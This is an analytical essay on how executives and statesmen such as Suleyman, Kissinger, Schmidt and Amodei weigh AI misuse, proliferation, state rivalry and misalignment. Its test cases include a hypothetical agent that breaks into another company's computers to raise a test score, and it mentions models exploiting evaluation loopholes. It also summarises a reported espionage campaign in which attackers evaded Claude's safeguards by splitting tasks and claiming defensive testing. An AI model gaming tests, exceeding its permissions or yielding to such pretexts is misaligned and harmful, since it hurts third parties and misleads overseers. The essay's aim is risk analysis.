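# Misuse or misalignment: how executives and statesmen describe the dangers of AI

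## The authors and the kinds of danger they describe

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several people who have run large technology companies or held high state office have published books and long essays on the dangers of artificial intelligence. An *establishment author* is anyone who writes on AI from such a position. Many of these authors see the danger as coming from people, such as terrorists who get a chatbot's help with a pathogen, states that race one another into a war, and governments that watch everyone all the time. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, tend to give at least as much attention to the danger that the systems themselves may pursue things nobody asked for and may be hard to stop. The disagreement over how to weigh these two dangers is substantive, but it is also confusing because the authors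 often use the same words to mean different things.

### The authors and their texts

Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, took up AI late in life. He published *The Age of AI* in 2021 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The book came out a year before ChatGPT and predates the other works discussed here. *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. According to Kirkus Reviews (2024), *Genesis* is much concerned with AI in government, where people might object to surrendering their free will to a machine that always chose correctly, while autocrats might welcome the idea.

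Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Inflection AI, and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he co-wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, presents containment as the essential challenge of the age. By containment, Suleyman means keeping the power to limit, steer or shut down a technology. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and describes the kind his team at Microsoft would build.

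Schmidt's third text is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance between great powers and put hacking and virology within reach of rogue actors. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and his background is in safety research rather than high office.

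Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the latest text, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He discusses five risks in turn. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

| Date | Text | Authors | Danger it puts first |
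|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *The Age of AI* | Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher | Machines that reach results people cannot explain, and what this does to human understanding and to security |
| 2023 | *The Coming Wave* | Suleyman and Bhaskar | Powerful technologies that spread fast and weaken the nation state |
| November 2024 | *Genesis* | Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie | Human judgement giving way to machines, above all in government (on the account in Kirkus Reviews) |
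| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Conflict between great powers, then the spread of AI to rogue actors |
| November 2025 | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Suleyman | Failure to contain and align systems that keep improving themselves |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | "Autonomy risks", the danger from the AI systems themselves |

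The last column needs some caution, because an author can discuss a danger first without thinking it the gravest. Amodei first asks whether AI systems might turn on people, then supposes that problem solved and asks what terrorists could do with obedient systems, and then what governments could do. He writes that the misuse of AI to seize power should worry us more than its misuse by individuals and small groups, "likely substantially more so", but he doesn't rank either against autonomy risks. Suleyman writes more plainly that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to keep superintelligence contained and aligned "before we even deal with the bad actors". Two years earlier he had written about technologies that spread too fast, so his two texts fall on different sides of the dispute.

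### The dangers, defined

*Misuse* is harm that a person, group or state intentionally causes with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the system may work exactly as its makers designed it, with the harm coming entirely from human intent.

*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, whatever they then do with it. A hospital that downloads a model with expert knowledge of viruses adds to proliferation and harms nobody. The worry is about numbers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, observe that when many actors hold a dangerous technology, it takes only one to cause a disaster. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each such person has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of ever carrying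 out an attack. The chance of at least one attack among N people is then

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

which comes to 26 percent for 30,000 people and 95 percent for 300,000. Nobody in the larger group is any more dangerous than anybody in the smaller one.

*Geopolitical risk* is harm from rivalry between states over AI: war, coercion, sabotage, or corners cut in a race. It can arise even if only two states have the technology and neither wants a war, so a ban on further spread would not remove it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a nuclear example. States deter nuclear attack by keeping missiles and submarines that could survive a first strike and hit back. If AI helped a rival track those weapons, a state with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if the fighting itself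 involved no AI.

*Information risks* are risks of damage to what people know, believe or can check. A forged video of a candidate is both an information risk and a case of misuse, but in other cases nobody intends the damage. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6 percent after several months of working with it.

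In that clinic, the software did what the clinicians asked, and the harm was to their own skills. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues something its developers and users did not want, and *alignment* is the work of making it pursue what they do want. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its behaviour scores well. Because they do not write out its aims line by line, those aims can differ from the intended ones in more than one way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. Plain errors are different from misalignment, since a model that invents a court case may simply not know the law.

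*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is its main suspected cause, and writers often conflate the two. If an engineer notices that a system is cheating and retrains it, there was misalignment but no loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that the converse is also possible, because enough disruption by AI can make humans lose control without any AI system gaining it. The paper also rightly criticizes most writing on the subject for never defining control. It mentions earlier work that would grade cases by severity and duration, which helps a little, since a system that escapes its operators for an afternoon hardly belongs in the same category as one that escapes for good.

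"Autonomy" is the most confusing word here because it is used in different senses. As a technical term, it usually means an AI system's capacity to act for long periods without human direction, which is a selling point as well as a hazard. Amodei's "autonomy risks" are misalignment and the loss of control that could follow. The "risks to human autonomy" in the *International AI Safety Report* concern people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them, so they belong with information risks.

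### Earlier ways of sorting the dangers

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They thought both categories captured only the last step in a chain of causes, and they proposed a third perspective, structure. They distinguish the three by asking whose different behaviour would have prevented the harm. Misuse could have been prevented if a malicious person had had other motives or no access to the system, and an accident if an engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. Changing any one person would barely reduce a structural risk, because the incentives would push the next person the same way. They compare it to an avalanche, where the useful question may be why the slope became so steep.

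Their best example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better vision software would not have prevented the crash, even though it looks like an accident on the surface.

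Hendrycks and colleagues divide the dangers into four classes. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, propaganda and surveillance. AI race covers the competitive pressure that leads companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents that come from complex systems and the firms that run them, and rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control. They label the causes intentional, environmental, accidental and internal, respectively, and propose remedies for each. The main change from the 2019 scheme is a separate class for dangers that come from a system's own aims, which the earlier scheme would have grouped with errors such as a self-driving car misreading the road.

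The *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, beside reliability failures such as fabricated information and faulty code. It splits information risks between two classes, with influence and manipulation under malicious use and the weakening of people's critical thinking under systemic risks. Its chapter on risks has no heading for rivalry between states, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues put first in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Someone reading the report's table of contents would therefore get a rather different idea of the main problems from someone reading that paper, though neither text would be wrong about any fact.

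### Three test cases

#### A thief steals a model and releases it

If a thief copies the weights of a powerful model from a company's servers and posts them online, the danger is proliferation. Many people now have a model that only one company had, even if none of them has used it yet. Anyone can run or alter a model with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that once such a model is released, nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is watching. This makes later misuse more likely and harder to trace.

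The theft itself is harder to classify. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list theft and leaks as organizational risks, alongside the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, because better security would have prevented the loss of the model. They list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. A thief who posts a model file therefore falls into a different class from one who releases a running agent on the internet, although little more than a decision separates the two. If the agent then pursues aims of its own, the crime has led to misalignment, which is one of the cascades *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to when it warns that misuse can enable misalignment.

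#### An agent attacks a company nobody told it to attack

A developer tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to get the best score it can on a test. The agent works out that another company's computers hold something that would help, and breaks into them. This is a form of misalignment called specification gaming, because the agent got a high score without showing the skill the developer wanted to measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it an accident, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would put it under rogue AIs, and the *International AI Safety Report* would count it as a malfunction. As long as the developer's staff can shut the agent down, they have not lost control of it.

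To the victim, the incident looks like any other cyberattack. Cyberattacks are a standard example of malicious use, so anyone who classified incidents by their effects would wrongly put this one in that category. The developer also played a part. The *International AI Safety Report*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer that gave such an agent open internet access could hardly claim to be surprised.

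Negligence of this sort doesn't fit naturally into a scheme with only accidents and misuse. A reader raised the problem in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover). The reader took the post to mean that much of the danger might come from events that are negligent but not intended, which would fall between the two classes. The safety researcher Rohin Shah countered that calling something an accident excuses nobody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about how people talk about products. But then calling something an accident means only that nobody intended the harm, and leaves open who should have prevented it.

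#### A ruler uses an obedient AI to seize power

If a head of government orders an AI system to track opponents, fly the police drones and keep him in office for good, and the system obeys perfectly, the danger is misuse. Amodei calls this kind misuse for seizing power. He notes that autocrats have so far needed other people to carry out their orders, and that how inhumane people are willing to be has limits that AI systems need not share.

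Alignment does not help here and may make things worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) hold that misaligned AI agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. The case also shows a gap in the definition of alignment, which refers to what "developers and users" want as though they wanted the same thing. If the developer had trained the system to refuse such orders and the ruler had it retrained to obey them, it would be aligned with the ruler but not with the developer.

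The citizens cannot correct or stop the system, but the ruler can. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside *anyone's* control, so this case does not qualify. The narrower definition is more useful because the two problems need different remedies. The citizens' problem is a man with too much power, and a court or an army that could refuse him might have helped them, while better training would help against a system that nobody commands. If the ruler also uses the system against neighbouring countries, the case becomes a geopolitical one as well.

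### Why the weighting matters

Each of these dangers calls for different measures, and some of the measures conflict. Someone who thinks misuse is the main danger will mostly want to restrict access by guarding the weights, checking customers, blocking requests for help with pathogens, and keeping advanced chips from hostile states. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. These measures don't protect against a misaligned system in its developer's own data centre, where the people with access are the ones who built it. To reduce that danger, developers have to change how they train their models, or how fast, by using other training methods, researching what goes on inside a model, and taking time to test it before anyone relies on it.

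The three cases show that the two sets of measures overlap little. Strong security around the weights would stop the thief, but it would do nothing about the agent, which runs with its developer's permission, and little about the ruler, who already has access or can take it. Better alignment training would stop the agent, but it would also give the ruler a more dependable tool. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted governments and companies would let fewer potential terrorists use it, but give each of those few more power over everyone else.

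Some measures don't force a choice between reducing misuse and reducing misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods that don't increase misuse are possible in principle. They look to robustness, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance to reduce the risk from aligned systems. Amodei would start with the same kind of law for both autonomy risks and bioterrorism, requiring companies to disclose their tests and findings.

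Amodei sees a "genuine tension" between taking the time to build AI systems carefully enough that they do not threaten humanity and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. He proposes denying those states chips and chip-making equipment, which would give democracies a lead of a few years, and using part of that lead to build more carefully. The more an author fears misalignment relative to Beijing, the more of the lead they will want to use, from almost none to all of it.

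## Misuse and proliferation as the main threat

Mustafa Suleyman made the fullest case for putting misuse and proliferation first in September 2023, in *The Coming Wave*, and in the interviews he gave to promote it. The book treats AI together with synthetic biology, the design and alteration of living organisms. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable AI keeps getting cheaper.
2. Cheap technology spreads to almost everyone.
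3. Small groups therefore gain powers that only states used to have.
4. States are already too weak to absorb the shock.
5. So the main threat is the spread of power.

Misuse and proliferation can be dangerous even if AI has no aims of its own. Evidence since 2023 gives considerable support to the claim that AI spreads fast, but much less to the claim that it makes small groups as dangerous as states.

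### Falling costs and the spread of models

Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to planes, follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. In a passage reproduced in Lanre Dahunsi's *Book Summary*, they describe how competition drives this process. Demand for a good product draws in rivals, who make cheaper versions with more features, which creates more demand.

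Suleyman gave an example from AI in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Three years later, he said, people were getting similar capabilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. He conceded that the computing power needed to train such a model had not fallen nearly as much. But a small model costs far less to run, so many more people can experiment with it.

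But this describes the price of a fixed level of capability, and the best available system has been getting more expensive. In the same interview Suleyman said that Inflection AI, his company at the time, would have 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips running by December and would train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months. Hardly any terrorist group can do that. So at any given moment a few companies hold the most capable systems, and they and their governments have some time to find out what those systems can do and prepare for it before everyone else has them.

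How much time they have depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Suleyman told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that open source would stay two to three years behind for at least the next five years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines scores from many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Both estimates are far below what Suleyman expected.

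The difference matters because AI improves quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. An open model that trails by L months can then complete tasks that are shorter than the best closed model's by a factor of

2^(L/4)

A lag of three months gives a factor of 1.7, and eight months gives 4. Suleyman's two to three years would have given a factor of 64 to 512. Under his forecast, governments would have had years to study a dangerous capability before anyone could download it, rather than the few months that the later estimates imply.

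Neither estimate shows that dangerous capabilities spread as fast as test scores do. A developer can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and a model that matches its rivals on mathematics questions may still be worse at a long hacking job or at virology. Both estimates date from 2025, and a single release can change the lag. They also measure when a comparable model appears, which is before a malicious group has the hardware and skill to use it.

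The historical half of the argument is weaker. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) expect professional historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic. Suleyman's list of 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread across the world, also has a selection problem. People call a technology general-purpose largely because it spread widely, so such a list could hardly include one that didn't.

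Suleyman accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception, among the most contained technologies in history. But according to Wally Boston's summary of the book, he adds that the problem remains unsolved as long as a bad actor might still get one. The New Statesman reports that he thinks the next case will be different because nuclear bombs were too expensive for all but the most advanced economies, while AI and engineered biology may be within reach of any terrorist group or religious cult.

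AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count and withhold. Suleyman thought the first American export controls were probably slowing China by 30 to 50 percent, and that losing the next generation of chips would hurt it far more. Once trained, however, a model is a file that anyone can copy, like other software. Models spread quickly mainly because companies choose to publish these files, which a government could forbid. This weakens the claim that proliferation is a law of history, but it fits Suleyman's practical advice. He objected to what he called "naive open source", publishing every new generation of models whatever it can do. He did not object to publishing the models of 2023, and thought it good that Meta had released Llama 2.

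### What small groups can do with it

Suleyman's most vivid example comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers was falling. These machines print strands of DNA, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person "has the capacity to kill a billion people", given the motivation. The audience looked for reasons to disbelieve it. Suleyman, by his own account, said nothing and went to dinner with the others.

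Suleyman later coined a term for this reaction, *pessimism aversion*, the tendency to look away from conclusions one finds too dark. The term is useful, but it also makes disagreement look like avoidance. Some of the people in that room may have had a good objection, that printing DNA is only one step in making a pathogen. The rest is laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, which people mostly learn by practicing and making mistakes under supervision. AI could help with that work. Suleyman told Wiblin that a model can act as a coach, telling a person where to get tools and what to try when something goes wrong in the lab. He also said that much of this knowledge was already on the web, so the right question is what new risk a given model adds.

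Hong and colleagues tested that question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, they ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Both attempted a series of tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

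The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

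This study is the best available evidence, and it should lower anyone's confidence that a chatbot could have turned an amateur into a bioterrorist in 2025. It doesn't settle much else. Fewer than ten of the 153 participants finished the sequence, so even a doubling of the completion rate could easily have gone undetected. The models tested are now more than a year old. The participants were also novices, while the more worrying user may be someone with half the necessary training, or a small team, who needs help with one step.

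Suleyman worries about "unintentionally dangerous" actors as well as bad ones. According to Boston's summary, he cites a 2014 American risk assessment that put the chance of a major laboratory leak over ten years at 91 percent, and the chance of a resulting pandemic at 27 percent. If those figures are roughly right, professional laboratories with safety rules are already a serious hazard, and a larger number of amateur ones would add to it even if none meant harm.

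*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI agents, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They breached a small number of these targets. To get past the model's safeguards, they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

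Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its results.

This case only partly supports Suleyman's argument, because the attackers were working for a state. They had the people and money to run such operations before AI existed, and nobody knows how much less they would have achieved without it. The case shows that an agent can do most of the labour of an intrusion, which small groups lack, but it does not show a small group using an agent this way. The attackers also used a closed model, which allowed Anthropic to notice them and shut their accounts. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have been watching.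 The account comes from Anthropic alone, and the 80 to 90 percent is its own estimate. It did not publish the technical traces that outside researchers would need to check the account.

Defenders can use the same tools, but these help more against hacking than against biological attacks. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner fix it, and a fix can reach millions of machines in a day. No defence against a new virus can be deployed that quickly, since even a vaccine designed overnight has to go through trials, factories and clinics. The claim that cheap AI favours small attackers over states therefore seems more plausible for biology than for hacking, even though the direct evidence so far is weak for biology and stronger for hacking.

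### How much states can absorb

Suleyman thinks governments can't cope with these small groups, which makes his claim about them more important. A state offers its citizens order and public services in exchange for a monopoly on force, an arrangement he calls the grand bargain. He thinks it is already failing under distrust, populism and stagnant incomes, and expects AI to strain it further with new kinds of violence, far more misinformation, job losses and catastrophic accidents.

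In his *Book review* on LessWrong, Peter McCluskey questions Suleyman's claim that widespread job losses would ruin tax receipts just when people most need welfare. He points out that many governments handled a sudden loss of jobs for at least a year at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. He also argues that a large AI workforce would create plenty of wealth, and sees no obvious reason why governments would struggle to tax it. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who also reviewed the book, thinks more broadly that Suleyman overstates the threat and leaves out how institutions gradually adjust to a technology as it arrives.

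This is a fair criticism of the book's tone, but adaptation takes time, and Suleyman's main worry is that there will be little of it. A welfare office can adjust over a few budgets, but a public health system has to respond to a pandemic in weeks. Worley's objection applies much better to the slow shocks on Suleyman's list than to the sudden ones.

Suleyman's argument has a deeper problem because it needs governments to be both weak and strong. They must be too fragile to absorb the shock, yet he told Wiblin that nation states have to address most of the threats he describes. He dismisses the idea that deft regulation will be enough as "the classic pessimism-averse answer" (quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*), but his ten steps towards containment include audits, export controls, governments that build technology themselves, and a treaty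 modelled on the nuclear one. NDU Press (2025) concludes that no single state should expect to contain the spread alone, so containment has to be international, which would demand even more of the governments he describes as failing.

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of these proposals "deeply naive". They mainly criticise the idea of an Apollo programme for AI safety. They doubt that AI safety resembles the moon landing, which was daunting but had a goal everyone could agree on. They also suspect Suleyman of the pessimism aversion he finds in others.

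Suleyman would probably accept much of this. He ends his first chapter by saying that containment looks impossible but must be possible, so he knows his proposals fall short of the problem he describes. His critics have shown that he has no convincing solution, but not that states are in better shape than he thinks.

### The opposite danger

When Wiblin asked whether Inflection was speeding up a dangerous race, Suleyman answered that "the primary threat to the nation-state is the proliferation of power". He was ranking only threats to the stability of states. A reader who cares most about the survival of the species, or about the freedom of people who live under a stable dictatorship, could accept all of his argument and still rank another danger higher.

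Suleyman then added that centralised power carries a different threat, authoritarianism, which is "equally bad". If so, it is hard to see how proliferation can be the primary threat. The most natural reading is that he expects power to spread by default and to become concentrated mostly as a reaction. This fits the book, where he expects some governments to respond to the risk of catastrophe with mass surveillance and fears a drift towards "everyone being watched, all the time". The dilemma, as he calls it, is that openness leads to catastrophe and the attempt to prevent catastrophe leads to dystopia, with only a narrow path between them.

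But AI can also concentrate power without terrorists provoking it. Suleyman expects the same wave of technology to create vast companies and strengthen authoritarian governments while also empowering small movements. If he is right, stopping the spread of models is not obviously safer.

The argument also needs the premise that the systems themselves are not yet dangerous, which Suleyman added in the interview. Without it, even if cheap AI does spread, arm small groups and overwhelm states, the argument shows only that misuse is a serious danger, not that it is the main one.

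### Misuse now, autonomy in a decade

Suleyman had said that within two years an AI might be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. He had also said that nobody would need to slow down AI for perhaps ten years. Wiblin saw a tension between these claims, because an AI that could run a company seemed close to being dangerous.

Suleyman first said that the two-year version of the prediction allowed for minor human oversight, with a person registering the company and managing the bank account. He then called a model that is dangerous in itself "really fundamentally different" from one that helps people with bad intentions. He saw no evidence that AI was heading for runaway self-improvement or could cause mass harm on its own, and he stood by "a decade timeframe". He agreed with Wiblin's summary that misuse is a problem for the next couple of years and a model acting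 against human efforts to control it is a problem for ten years' time and beyond. Suleyman called this the key distinction between misuse and autonomy.

He explained that by ten years he meant only the medium term, beyond the short term but under twenty years, and not a precise forecast. At a conference in Oxford in 2011, he had watched everyone in the room write down on a shared sheet of paper when they expected human-level AI, and the answers differed enormously. He also put the chance of some kind of existential threat within the decade at "a nontrivial percentage".

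He named two capabilities that would make him expect the danger sooner. One is a model designed to act independently by default, setting its own goals and choosing its own tools without human oversight. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither.

These remarks are much more careful than some others Suleyman made the same month. In *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, Confino (2023) reported his view that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss. In VentureBeat's *DeepMind cofounder is tired of knee-jerk bad takes about AI*, he said that superintelligence scenarios were not the most pressing worries, but he hesitated to call anyone silly when so much was unknown. By the end of the interview with Wiblin, he called misalignment "a super critical issue"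 that needed ten times as many people, and explained that he had been reluctant to discuss it for tactical reasons.

Wiblin's last question exposed a weakness in using the ten-year estimate to set priorities. If alignment takes twelve years to solve and the danger is ten years away, work that starts today will finish two years late. Misalignment could therefore be more urgent even if misuse is more imminent, because urgency also depends on how long a solution takes. Suleyman immediately agreed that the research mattered, so the estimate remains only a claim about what will go wrong first.

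He said that larger models had turned out to be easier to align, which did give him one reason to think the solution might come easily. Critics of GPT-3 had predicted that such models would always be racist and toxic, but developers were getting "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours" from their successors. This was true of the chatbots of 2023, which developers had trained largely on human ratings of their answers, a method known as RLHF. McCluskey thinks the method looks adequate only if alignment is fairly easy anyway. People can't rate aims that have yet to show up in a model's answers.

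### Self-improvement in *The Coming Wave*

The book gives autonomy more attention than the interview suggests. Autonomy is one of four features that make the coming wave hard to contain. The others are asymmetry (a small actor can have a huge effect), hyper-evolution (the technology improves very fast) and omni-use (it serves almost any purpose). Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's remark about AI systems "conducting their own R&D cycles". The extreme risks he lists in the first chapter include AI-powered cyberattacks, automated wars, engineered pandemics and, last, a world subject to "unexplainable and yet seemingly omnipotent forces". The clearest warning about losing control is in the prologue, which an AI wrote. It says people could create systems "beyond our control".

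Suleyman says less about superintelligence. He expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, and he focuses mostly on an intermediate stage he calls artificial capable intelligence, in which a system can complete a wide range of complex tasks but is still far from fully general. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that, for now, it doesn't matter whether a system understands anything or is self-aware: "All that matters is what the system can do."

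Judging AI systems by what they can do is sensible when the concern is misuse, because a chatbot could help a terrorist with chemistry whether or not it understands the subject. Their abilities aren't enough to judge misalignment, because two equally capable systems may behave differently when nobody is checking.

McCluskey found that Suleyman advises against recursive self-improvement and autonomy but "devotes just one sentence to that". He wondered whether Suleyman considered such a rule any more important than a ban on using AI in election campaigns. The interview gives some reason for this doubt. When Wiblin asked which commitments should become law, Suleyman named audits of the size of a company's latest model, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching in bioweapons, and a ban on electioneering. He did not mention self-improvement, although audits of model size might help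 to detect it.

McCluskey's other complaint is that Suleyman is "vague about what failure looks like". Suleyman writes of an existential threat to nation states, and much later of "an existential risk to the species", but McCluskey thought the rest of the book much calmer than either phrase. Suleyman's decision to put proliferation first is hard to test because the collapse of several weak states and the death of everybody would both count as failures of containment, and a reader can't tell which he has in mind.

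The book also makes Suleyman's ten-year timeline harder to defend. In a passage McCluskey quotes, it forecasts that an AI will pass the business test with a few human interventions within about a year and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". That would be between 2026 and 2028, well before the ten years Suleyman gave Wiblin for when to worry about autonomy. He could reply, as he did in the interview, that useful autonomy need not be an existential threat. But an agent that can choose a product, have it made, negotiate the price and sell it without supervision is already using tools and setting intermediate goals. It lacks only the freedom to choose its final goal, and a misaligned agent can have the wrong final goal without having chosen it.

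### The decade estimate in 2026

Suleyman's estimate can be checked before the ten years are up by tracking the two capabilities that he said might bring the danger forward. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures something close to the first. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model when Suleyman spoke to Wiblin, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By May 2026 it had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. That is more than a 270-fold increase in about three years.

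The numbers are less reliable than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and the figure for GPT-5 predates the correction. METR also regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable, because its set of tasks contains too few long ones. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for a company to give it unsupervised access to its bank account. In every test a person chose the task, so the time horizon shows how long a model can work towards a goal it was given, while Suleyman was worried about models that set their own goals.

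The most direct figure on self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Suleyman had described a model that updates its own code and retrains itself. Claude does not do that, and people at Anthropic supervise the work it leads. But if a model does a growing share of the research that produces its successor, the company is moving in the direction he warned about.

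This figure deserves even more caution than METR's. Anthropic defined the categories, studied its own staff and used its own models to make the ratings. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The share of work that a model leads is also a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, because staff may have given the model the easiest quarter of the work.

Neither measurement refutes Suleyman's ten-year estimate, which runs until 2033, and he always allowed that useful agents might appear long before dangerous ones. But he said in advance which two developments should make people expect the danger sooner. Three years later both are well under way, and the measurements would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse that conclusion. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 2023 should now expect the autonomy problem sooner than they did then. Suleyman's November 2025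 essay, which puts superintelligence ahead of bad actors, suggests that he now expects it sooner too.

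## AI as a contest between states

The danger Suleyman described in 2023 grows as more people gain a capability. Kissinger and Schmidt wrote more about a danger that can arise between just two states. If the United States and China both expect the first superintelligence to give its owner power over everyone else, either might act recklessly to avoid coming second, even if neither government wanted a war and no terrorist ever obtained the technology.

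### The dilemma before the first superintelligence

A *security dilemma* arises when a state can't make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. If it builds missiles for defence, its neighbours can't be sure of the motive, so they build their own, and everyone ends up poorer and more frightened.

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie apply this idea to the time just before the first superintelligence. Whoever gets there first may want to make their lead permanent, and will suspect their rivals of planning the same. A state could try to do this without open war by blocking its rivals' projects, for instance through sabotage that is hard to detect. Each side then has a reason to move early, and knows that the other does too.

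An arms race in tanks is less dangerous than a race for superintelligence because a country with 900 tanks is hardly at the mercy of one with 1,000, and spies can count the tanks. Superintelligence might leave the runner-up helpless, since a machine that does science better than people could speed up work on every other weapon. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how close a laboratory is to building such a machine. If the technology arrives gradually and neither country gets far ahead, the dilemma becomes more like that of a tank race.

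### Kissinger and Allison's proposal

Kissinger had already suggested a remedy in October 2023, a few weeks before his death. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed talks between Washington and Beijing that would draw on what Washington and Moscow learned during the Cold War.

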